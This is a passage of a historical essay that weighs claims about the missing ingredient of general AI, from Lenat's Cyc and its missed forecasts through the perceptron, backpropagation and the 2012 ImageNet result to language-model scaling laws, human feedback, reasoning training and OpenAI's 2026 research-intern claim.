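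Lenat and colleagues estimated that the second phase would take about 150 person-years, at one paragraph per person per day. Liu treats this as the total for both phases, but the 1985 article applies it only to the data enterers and warns that the first part would go much more slowly. Lenat's 1986 estimate for the complete system is usually given as 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

Lenat and colleagues also wrote down what would count as failure, and few others who have claimed to know the missing ingredient of AGI have offered anything so easy to check. In autumn 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. They expected that number to fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand, and said that if it did not, they would have learned something about common sense. If they could not represent one article of each type within a few years, it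 would be "time to rethink the entire project".

By 1990 the group had decided to encode only what encyclopedias leave out, instead of their contents. It could then no longer count new entries per article, so the tests lapsed. The group also replaced Cyc's basic language with a form of logic. Cyc had stored its knowledge in frames, which are records with labelled slots such as "colour: grey". Lenat (1995) explained in *CYC*, a progress report, that frames were awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", for beliefs about other people's wishes, and for statements about other statements. McCarthy had been right to doubt the foundations, and the group rewrote them about five years after the start.

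### Predictions that Cyc would soon read

Lenat planned for people to "prime the pump" by entering enough knowledge by hand for Cyc to understand ordinary English. Cyc would then learn the rest by reading and later by doing its own experiments. He argued that learning takes place at the edge of what one already knows, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn almost nothing. The table lists the dates he gave, most of which Liu collected.

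| Year | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The pump would be primed by 1995 | In 1995 the staff were still entering the knowledge by hand |
| 1991 | At about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995, Cyc would gain knowledge more readily by reading than from its staff | It had about 1 million in 1995 |
| 1995 | He had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2006 people checked sentences that Cyc's software had gathered automatically, and about half were correct |
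| 2001 | Volunteers on the internet would enter 10 million assertions in 2002. Cyc would have 100 million by 2007 and know everything humanity knows by 2011 | It had about 15 million in 2015 |
| 2015 and 2016 | The pump was 95% primed, and then Cyc was "done" except for specialist knowledge | In 2023 people still checked each new entry by hand before adding it |

Every date Lenat got wrong was too early. He gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate how well calibrated he was, but a forecaster who learned from these errors would have set the next date much later than he did. A listener who heard only his dates would not have guessed that he and Mary Shepherd had started in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success", as he wrote in the 1995 report.

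Lenat's estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed also changed. In 1995 he described the original plan as writing a million axioms by hand, enough for the program to start learning in the mid-1990s. In the same report he wrote that Cyc had about a million after a person-century of work, and that the group was only now "moving toward the transition point". By then he had already told an interviewer that the figure was 10 million. In 2001 he thought a typical person knew about 100 million things, and in 2015 he considered the job nearly finished at 15 million. Cyc failed a fair test of his original hypothesis, because it had a million axioms and had not reached the transition point.

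According to Liu, Cyc eventually contained about 30 million assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million. It took nearly six times as much labour as estimated in 1986 and had 120 times as many entries, although the two counts of entries may not be strictly comparable because an assertion can be a simple fact. Liu's figures for the mid-1990s match those in Lenat's report, and the final totals are consistent with each other, since Cyc's staff cost about $100,000 per person-year throughout.

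Liu found one possible sign that the pump was working. Adding an assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. But if knowledge made further knowledge easier to acquire, the cost should have collapsed at some point, and a sevenfold fall over several decades is small by that standard. The fall may also reflect a change in the kind of knowledge being added. After 2015 most new entries probably came from commercial projects, and it is easier to encode a bank's written rules than to work out common knowledge about things like fruit.

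### Nobody outside could check

Public tests might have settled much of this by the early 2000s, and Lenat had chosen the kind of test himself. In the 1995 report he asked how a program could tell who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and how the answer changes if "feared" becomes "advocated". Researchers later assembled many pairs like this, called Winograd schemas, and Lenat kept recommending them for more than twenty years as a test of real understanding. Liu searched for Cyc's score on them and found none.

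Lenat kept his work private even before Cyc, and did not publish the code of the Automated Mathematician or Eurisko. In 1984 two critics argued that his thesis described the Automated Mathematician too vaguely for anyone to rebuild it. He agreed that he should have provided the code, but still did not. He often said the code was lost. After his death, people found both programs in the backup files of Stanford's AI laboratory.

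Commercial interests made Cyc even harder for outsiders to evaluate. In 1995 Lenat turned the project into a company, Cycorp, which was funded by contracts, about half of them from the American government around 2005. From 2001 Cycorp released a small part of its knowledge as OpenCyc, with a larger version for researchers, but it discontinued OpenCyc in 2017 and the research version around 2019. By then it had also taken most of its documentation off the web. Papers about Cyc mostly described new ways to add knowledge and seldom reported what anyone had achieved with it.

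Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to Lenat's aims, tried to assess Cyc in 2015 but could not, because nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Several organisations had evaluated it privately but had not released the results. Davis and Marcus could not even find out how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with special subjects such as terrorism or medical records.

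Liu found only two Cyc applications with detailed public descriptions. One, which ran from 2004 to 2008, was a database of terrorists and their attacks for the American government. The other helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for heart research. A doctor typed a request in restricted English, the software suggested possible meanings, and the doctor clicked on the right ones. Both systems seem to have been useful, but neither needed Cyc to read freely written English. In 2016, when Lenat declared Cyc done, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that a new company, Lucid, was working with the same hospital, talking to other customers and developing a personal assistant with Cyc's general knowledge.

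Former employees have written on internet forums that programmers often produced by hand the answers that Lenat believed Cyc was deducing from general principles. These accounts are anonymous, and Liu rightly treats them as rumour. Because of Cycorp's secrecy, critics also can't prove that Cyc lacked an ability the company never demonstrated. But Lenat was the one predicting that Cyc would soon learn by itself, and he had both the program and a test. An outsider could reasonably give his later dates very little weight.

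### The defence, and the other route

Marcus, who co-wrote Lenat's last paper, wrote after Lenat died in 2023 that Cyc was something between a success and a failure. He thought that Lenat had "picked the critical mountain that we still must cross", even if others would need a different approach. He also noted that Cycorp was still in business, as very few AI companies of its age are, and that Cyc's biggest problem from an academic point of view was that it was proprietary. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades, told Marcus that the project was the first to show that symbolic methods could cover significant portions of common sense.

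Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the wish for a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge like Cyc persists in the field. The 32 signatories include Forbus and at least two people who worked at Cycorp, so this judgement comes from inside the tradition.

The defenders are right that the expert systems of the 1980s were brittle because they lacked common sense. Lenat saw this earlier and more clearly than most. The Knowledge Principle has also held up well, since the most capable systems today contain far more knowledge than any expert system did.

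Lenat was wrong about how a machine could acquire common sense. He wrote in 1995 that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions" as who "they" refers to in a sentence, and concluded that people had to supply common sense before a machine could learn from text. Language models instead begin with random settings and learn by predicting the next word in a vast quantity of writing. Few people write down that police officers tend to fear violence more than they advocate it, but this fact affects what people write after a sentence about an arrest, so a program that keeps improving at predicting the words has to pick up much of what the writers took for granted. Lenat was probably right about the statistical methods of 1995, which mostly counted short runs of words, but he was wrong to apply his conclusion to every method that would ever learn from text alone.

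A defender of Cyc can reply that a model's common sense is unreliable. In 2023, Marcus cited an answer from Google's chatbot Bard that mixed truth with obvious nonsense in fluent paragraphs, and he added that a model may get a question right in one wording and wrong in another. Cyc could at least show the reasoning behind its answers. Models have improved greatly since Bard, so Marcus's example is weak evidence now, but the demand for reasoning that people can inspect does not depend on it.

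Lenat seems to have seen some of this himself. By his last paper, he thought the only thing still stopping Cyc from learning by reading was its poor understanding of ordinary English. In that paper, he and Marcus acknowledged that ChatGPT and Bard often understood English better than Cyc did, and hoped that such models might translate it into Cyc's language.

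## Neural networks from the perceptron to 2012

Language models got their common sense from a method whose basic parts are older than Cyc. While Simon and Newell were writing search programs in the late 1950s, other researchers were building machines out of artificial neurons and training them on examples. Most of the field abandoned this approach in the late 1960s, returned to it after 1986, lost interest again in the 1990s and adopted it almost completely after 2012.

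### What one layer can compute

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight (the strength of that input's connection) and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If its two inputs are each 0 or 1, a neuron with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 computes "and", because the total reaches the threshold only when both inputs are 1.

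Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, built a room-sized machine from such neurons and called it the perceptron. Its 400 light sensors fed 512 "association units" through fixed and mostly random wiring, and the association units fed eight output neurons. Only the weights between the association units and the output neurons could change, and electric motors turned the dials that stored them. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, gives the fullest account of the perceptron and the quarrel it started.

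To train it, someone showed it a pattern and compared each output with the right answer:

- If an output was 0 and should have been 1, the weights on the active connections went up a little.
- If it was 1 and should have been 0, they went down a little.
- If it was right, nothing changed.

In 1960 Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights performs a task correctly, this rule will find one in a finite number of steps. But for some tasks no such setting exists. The simplest is "exclusive or", whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ.

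| Inputs | Output wanted | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 is less than θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ is at least θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ is at least θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ is less than θ |

The two middle rows require w₁ + w₂ to be at least 2θ. Since θ is positive, the sum is greater than θ, which contradicts the last row. Training therefore cannot find weights that satisfy every row.

Adding one neuron, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output solves the problem. With the "and" settings above, the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1. It connects to the output neuron with a weight of −2. The output neuron also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

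| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Here a person chose the hidden unit's weights. Rosenblatt's rule can't find them, because it needs the right answer for each neuron it corrects, and the training examples give the right answer only for the output.

### What Rosenblatt claimed

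In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research, which paid for his work, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The machine did not exist yet, so he simulated it on an IBM 704. After 30 or 40 examples, the program learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field. It got 97 out of 100 right.

The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A few days later, the newspaper reported Rosenblatt's own predictions, under a headline that Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* gives as "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". He expected later perceptrons to recognise people and call out their names, and to handle print, handwriting and speech. He thought translating speech instantly into another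 language was only one step further, though a difficult one.

Machines now do all of these things, using networks descended from Rosenblatt's, but he had demonstrated almost none of them. His simulated perceptron compared pictures by how much they overlapped, not by their shapes, so it would have failed to separate squares from triangles if both had appeared at random on either side.

Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and the Times report attributed the expectation of a conscious machine to the Navy. But Rosenblatt also contributed to the hype, writing in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

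His technical writing was much more careful. In his 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of connections and how to separate a figure from its background. He sketched a "back-propagating error correction procedure", which sent corrections backwards from the output, but said that nobody had a quantitative theory of it. J. K. Hawkins had already written in a 1961 review, using exclusive or as his example, that extra layers could compute anything but nobody had found a general way to train them. This was an excellent gap claim because it was public and specific, and 25 years later researchers supplied exactly what he had said was missing.

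Researchers knew they needed a way to train networks with several layers, but this did not help them find one. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had invented his own rule for training single layers, told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several. In the mid-1960s he turned to antennas and filters, where his rule worked very well, and it was later used in telephone modems. The neural network group at Stanford Research Institute gave up on neural networks at about the same time and built Shakey, the robot whose abilities *Life* magazine exaggerated.

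### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's machine could partly get round the exclusive-or problem, since an association unit that happened to be wired to both inputs could act as the hidden unit. So in *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked more generally how much of the picture a single association unit must take as input. The hope was that each unit would cover a small part and the output neuron would combine the evidence.

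This can't work for some tasks. One is parity, deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even. (Exclusive or is parity for two points.) Minsky and Papert proved that at least one unit has to take input from every point, however large the picture is. Another is connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. The number of points a unit must take input from grows with the picture and reaches many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100.

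Their simplest proof about connectedness assumes that each unit takes input from only a small circle. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces that can be altered at the left end, the right end or both. Altering one end connects the figure, but altering both leaves it in pieces. The perceptron must classify the original figure as disconnected, so its total must be below the threshold. Altering either end alone must raise the total past the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so when both are altered the two increases add up, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, with the two ends as the two inputs.

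An ordinary computer program solves both tasks easily. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people also can't tell at a glance whether a large group has an odd or even number of dots, and that Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception. He also said that perceptron researchers had always seen the single layer as a first step.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several trained layers. They wrote that there was no reason to suppose the single layer's virtues would carry over, and gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". But they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Many readers still took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that there was some hostility behind the work and that he had thought neural networks were wasting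 research money. But he said that more than half the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do, and that a field looking for one universal mechanism was almost certain to misread it.

Muehlhauser quotes the textbook account, in which the book caused funding for neural networks to dwindle to almost nothing. Olazaran's interviews suggest that most of the damage came earlier. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute had already stopped, and Rosenblatt had failed to win large grants. Rosenblatt died in 1971. Olazaran attributes the defeat mainly to rhetoric and to which side had more powerful allies. These surely mattered, but Widrow said he left because he couldn't train the networks he wanted.

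Minsky, the best-known expert on the limits of neural networks, may have dismissed the missing piece soon afterwards. Paul Werbos, a Harvard doctoral student, said he visited Minsky in 1970 or 1971 with a way of training several layers and was told it wasn't promising. Minsky remembered the idea and told Olazaran that it was trivial, that it learned slowly and would tend to get stuck, and that computers were perhaps too slow for it in 1970. Werbos's thesis committee also didn't think it was enough for a doctorate, so he applied it to political forecasting in his 1974 thesis.

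### Backpropagation

David Parker, Yann LeCun, and the group of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams all rediscovered Werbos's method in the 1980s. It depends on a small change to the neuron. With a sharp threshold, a slight change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used a smooth curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1, so that every change to a weight moves the output a little. If *s* is the weighted sum (with the threshold built in), the output is 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>).

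Training then goes as follows:

1. Feed an example forwards through the network and note every neuron's output.
2. Give each output neuron an error signal, o(1 − o)(t − o), where o is its output and t is the target. The factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the curve, so it measures how easily the neuron can still be moved.
3. Give each hidden neuron a share of the blame. Multiply the error signal of every neuron it feeds by the weight of the connection between them, add these up, and multiply by the hidden neuron's own o(1 − o).
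4. Change each weight by a small constant × the error signal at its receiving end × the output at its sending end.

Suppose a hidden neuron outputs 0.6 and feeds an output neuron through a weight of 2. The output neuron produces 0.7 but should produce 1. Its error signal is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, and the hidden neuron's is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2 × 0.063, or about 0.030. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight between them rises from 2 to about 2.019. The weights that feed the hidden neuron can then change according to its error signal, and the same arithmetic works through any number of layers.

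Rumelhart and his colleagues published this method in 1986 and wrote that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge. In principle, the method can settle on weights that no small change improves, even though better ones exist. They claimed that this hardly ever mattered in practice and that the method led to solutions "in virtually every case". They didn't claim that it was guaranteed to work, that it modeled how real brains learn, or that it achieved general intelligence.

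Their evidence came from toy problems. A network learned exclusive or after 2,232 trials, and one with four inputs learned parity after 45,200. Minsky and Papert said nobody could tell whether the second figure was good or bad without a theory of why it took so long. Papert thought the demonstrations could have run "with ease" on the computers of 1970, which is hard to reconcile with Minsky's excuse for not pursuing the idea then. Papert also warned that networks "scale very badly", a reasonable worry given such small problems, but the forecast proved wrong.

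Larger examples soon followed. NETtalk, a network with about 18,000 connections built in a summer, learned to pronounce English text. After 50,000 trials it got 95% of its training material right, and 78% of new text from the same speaker. A commercial system with hand-written rules still did better.

In an interview in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Hinton himself listed backpropagation in the 1980s among the cases where AI had been overhyped. Networks with many layers, which should have been the most powerful, proved very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that they couldn't be trained from random starting weights.

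### The ImageNet contest of 2012

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at Toronto used neural networks to compete in a yearly contest in recognising photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports the results. Each program learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and then made five guesses for each new one. The Toronto entry's error rate, the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong, was 15.3%. The next best entry, which used features that people had designed, had an error rate of 26.2%. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest data had an error rate of 18.2%, which would also have won.

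The network had eight trained layers and 60 million weights, over 3,000 times as many as NETtalk. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning each of their detectors is a small set of weights applied at every position in the picture. A detector that learns to find an edge in one corner can therefore find it anywhere, whereas Rosenblatt's machine depended on overlap. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

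When the paper was reprinted in 2017, Krizhevsky and his colleagues added that deep networks had fallen short in the 1980s because they needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". They credited Fei-Fei Li and the others who made ImageNet with providing the "essential missing ingredient". In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever said that "the ideas were all there" and that data, computing power and the conviction to combine them had been missing.

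| Ingredient | When researchers had it |
|---|---|
| Neurons trained on examples | About 1960 |
| A way to train hidden layers | 1974, widely known from 1986 |
| Convolutional layers trained by backpropagation | About 1990 |
| Graphics chips open to general programming | From 2006 |
| Over a million labelled images | From 2009 |
| Simpler neurons that train faster | 2010 |
| Dropout | 2012 |

The dates support most of this account, but "all there" goes a little too far, because the core of the list was in print in 1986 but nobody could have written all of it then. The simpler neuron outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. A smaller test network using it reached the same accuracy six times as fast as one using the older kind, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. Dropout switches off a random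 half of the neurons in some layers for each training example, and without it the network memorised its examples instead of learning from them.

In 1990, someone who said that the main ingredients of machine vision were layered networks and backpropagation would have been right but unable to show it. Most experts disagreed for the next two decades. Around the time of the contest, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Sutskever said it was "pretty rational" to conclude that neural networks were going nowhere, because they were not the best method for almost anything. The people who supplied the missing data and computing power met doubt too. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, ImageNet attracted little attention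 for its first couple of years, and many people were sceptical in 2006 when Nvidia announced the software that opened its graphics chips to other uses.

Outsiders learn little from an expert's conviction, however, because Lenat was as convinced as Hinton. The useful difference was that neural networks eventually beat rival methods by eleven percentage points on a hard public test that their supporters had not designed. Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two. Lenat's project, Cyc, never published a score on the test he had recommended.

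Krizhevsky and his colleagues also predicted in 2012 that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and bigger datasets. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three, though more layers and other technical advances contributed. They were claiming that faster chips and more data would be enough, but only for better object recognition, and anyone could check their grounds for saying so. Later researchers turned the same idea into scaling laws and applied it to much larger goals.

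### Hinton changes his mind

By 2017 nobody had a better record on neural networks than Hinton. That September he spoke to an Axios reporter at a conference in Toronto. The blog post *What Neural Nets Really Are* reproduces the opening of the article, in which Hinton is "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and says, "My view is throw it all away and start again." In a further extract in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), he said that real progress would probably require entirely new methods, and that the future depended on some graduate student who distrusted everything Hinton had said. Other scientists at the conference thought backpropagation still had a central role.

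Hinton told Ford that the Axios report had left out the context. He had been talking about how the brain learns, which may not be by backpropagation, and had not meant that engineers should stop using it. He still suspected, though, that the brain had a method worth copying. If the Axios version is accurate, he was badly wrong about the near future, because the major advances of the next few years, including language models, all came from networks trained by backpropagation.

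In spring 2023, as he left Google, Hinton told interviewers that he had come to think backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's. He argued that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models of the time had perhaps one trillion, yet a model held far more factual knowledge than any person. He also said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

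Comparing models with brains doesn't settle which learning method is better. A model stores more knowledge than a person in fewer connections, but it also reads far more than anyone could in a lifetime. Sutskever, Hinton's former student, uses this difference in reading to argue that people learn by some better principle that machines still lack. Hinton and Sutskever, two of the three people behind the 2012 result, know backpropagation about as well as anyone, yet they came to opposite views on whether it falls short of the brain.

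## Scale as the last ingredient: language models, 2017 to 2026

By the end of the 2010s, a small group of researchers, many of them at OpenAI, thought that faster chips and more data would advance general intelligence as they had advanced photograph recognition. They believed the field already had the right kind of method and mostly needed to run it with far more computing power.

### The claim in its holders' words

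Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded its competitor Anthropic. In 2026 he described to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a document he had written there called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It argued that clever new techniques matter very little and that only a few things do. He recalled seven:

- the amount of raw computing power
- the quantity of data
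- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long training lasts
- an objective function (the score that training tries to improve) that "can scale to the moon"
- two items to do with keeping the calculations numerically stable

Amodei dates the document to 2017, but he also says that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, had just come out, which happened in June 2018. Either way, the list predates almost all of the development of large language models. He is harder to credit fully because the document was internal and he recited the list from memory about eight years later ("I think I listed seven of them"), when he already knew what had worked.

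Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), where he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers like to build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but holds the programs back once computing gets cheaper. He counted Deep Blue as a win for massive search, which Simon had denied, and he named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. He did not claim that the existing methods were enough for AGI. Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, told Amodei that Sutton was sceptical of language models, apparently because a machine with the core of human learning would not need special training to use a spreadsheet.

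In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern concluded that suitably designed networks would keep gaining new abilities simply by growing. Gwern admitted being surprised, like most people, that such a large increase had not run into diminishing returns.

Altman's statement of 5 January 2025 is vaguer than Amodei's list because it names no ingredients. Its only hint is that OpenAI had moved to a "next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning". The phrase "AGI as we have traditionally understood it" also has two readings. VentureBeat (2025) gave OpenAI's definition as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a different standard from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was plainer in Big Technology's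 *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview from spring 2026. He said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go, and that "it is going to go to AGI."

### What a scaling law measures

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers measure the error by the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A model that always gave it 10% would have a loss of about 2.3.

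The GPT models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each token, a transformer scores how relevant every earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the scores. During training it can process every position in a text at once, so it can use large numbers of graphics chips efficiently.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on varying amounts of text. Amodei was one of the authors. When they chose the best model size for each budget, the loss followed a smooth curve:

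L = (C₀ / C)<sup>0.05</sup>

C is the computing power spent on training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 2.5 typically gives the right token a probability of 8.2%. After a tenfold increase in computing power, the loss is 2.23 and the probability 10.8%, and after another it is 1.99 and 13.7%. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the computing power.

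These gains look poor for the money, but they were predictable, so a company could estimate how well a bigger model would do before paying for it. As models got better at predicting text, they also gained abilities that nobody had trained for. Amodei told Patel that he once gave GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough regression. The formula predicts only the loss, not which abilities will appear or when. When Patel asked in 2023 why scaling works, Amodei answered that nobody really knew.

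Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide additional computing power between a larger model and more training text. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. By their fit, a company with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on about the same amount of text.

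The split was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and text should grow in step, each by a factor of about 3.2 for a tenfold budget. They blamed part of the earlier error on the schedule by which training makes smaller and smaller adjustments, which Kaplan and colleagues had not fitted to the length of each run. With N for weights and D for tokens, their own formula was:

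L = 1.69 + 406/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 411/D<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.69 is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The other terms are penalties for limited model size and limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the formula by building Chinchilla, which used about as much computing power as Gopher but divided it differently between model size and text. The table gives the penalties for both models, in rounded figures.

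| Model | Weights | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla, a quarter as large but trained on more text, scored 67.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

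The correction did not change the list of ingredients, since size, text and computing power still determined the loss. But it is a useful warning about the phrase "only engineering remains". Some of the best-informed people in the field, with far better measurements than Simon or Lenat had, were badly wrong about the proportions, and finding the error took two years and another very large experiment.

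### Human feedback, reasoning and tools

GPT-3 was good at continuing text, which isn't the same as answering a question. OpenAI turned it into something like an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare two of the model's answers and say which is better.
2. A second network learns to predict their choices.
3. The model practises, and training strengthens whatever the second network scores highly.

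Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained with human feedback to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. For the full-sized model, this extra training took under 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. More scale could hardly have produced that improvement with so little extra computing power. ChatGPT came out of the same work.

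The next addition was reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model writes out its working on a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the steps more likely if the answer is right. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, solved 74% of the problems on an American high-school mathematics exam, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI published little about the method, so when Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI, outsiders could see that something had worked but not what it was. Two weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its own model, R1, and its results showed that Altman did have a real ingredient. A version trained with little more than automatic checks of its answers improved from about 16% to over 70% on the same exam.

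Patel objected in 2026 that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning, as Kaplan and colleagues had for training on text. Amodei replied that the gains looked the same, with scores on mathematics contests rising in step with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks. He added that language models began to generalise well when training moved from the narrow collection of fiction used for GPT-1 to the broad sample of the web used for GPT-2. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as companies move from contest mathematics to code and then to many other kinds of work.

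Tools were the last big addition. A model writes a request in a set format, such as a web search or code to run, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text in front of the model. The model can also keep notes in a file and read them later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that two years earlier his colleagues would have thought a model needed an enormous context (the amount of text it can take in at once), but shorter contexts and a "scratchpad" turned out to go "unreasonably far". So OpenAI's researchers had believed an ingredient was missing and then largely did without it.

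None of the three additions appears among the quantities in the 2020 scaling law. Amodei's list does better, because he puts both human feedback and reinforcement learning on reasoning under the scalable objective function. He had also co-written a 2017 paper with Paul Christiano and others in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from human comparisons of its behavior. Still, he deserves only moderate credit for that item, since almost any way of training a network has an objective function that somebody hopes will scale. Tools and written notes are on neither list. Anyone who thinks scale is enough can call them engineering, because they mostly change what surrounds the model rather than how it learns.

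### Predictions that came due

When Altman claimed to know how to build AGI, he also wrote that AI agents "may" start work alongside people during 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". The "may" means he was not strictly wrong, but OpenAI's own figures suggest the prediction came true somewhat late. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's typical researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day. The total running time of agents in the research organisation first exceeded the working hours of its people that summer. If agents hadn't yet transformed OpenAI in 2025, they probably hadn't transformed many other companies either.

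Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He later told Patel that this happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. As he retold it, the prediction wasn't limited to some places, so it was right about Anthropic but too broad as a general claim. He also called it a very weak criterion, since a model can write 90% of the lines long before it does 90% of a software engineer's work.

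OpenAI's research intern is the clearest case, because the company announced the goal a year ahead. In October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

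OpenAI published substantial evidence. Its agents put in 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked, and their success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. Attendance fell at the regular sessions several teams held to help colleagues with experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. But the agents still needed considerable direction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning was a tiny share of what the agents produced.

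OpenAI also chose the definition, collected the data and used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. The definition may have become easier to meet over time. Velikov's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* summarises an earlier interview with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and describes the planned intern as working on such tasks "independently", though that word may be Velikov's. OpenAI appears to have met its published definition on time, but it has not shown that the intern can work independently. It expects a full "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

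### What the systems could do by late 2026

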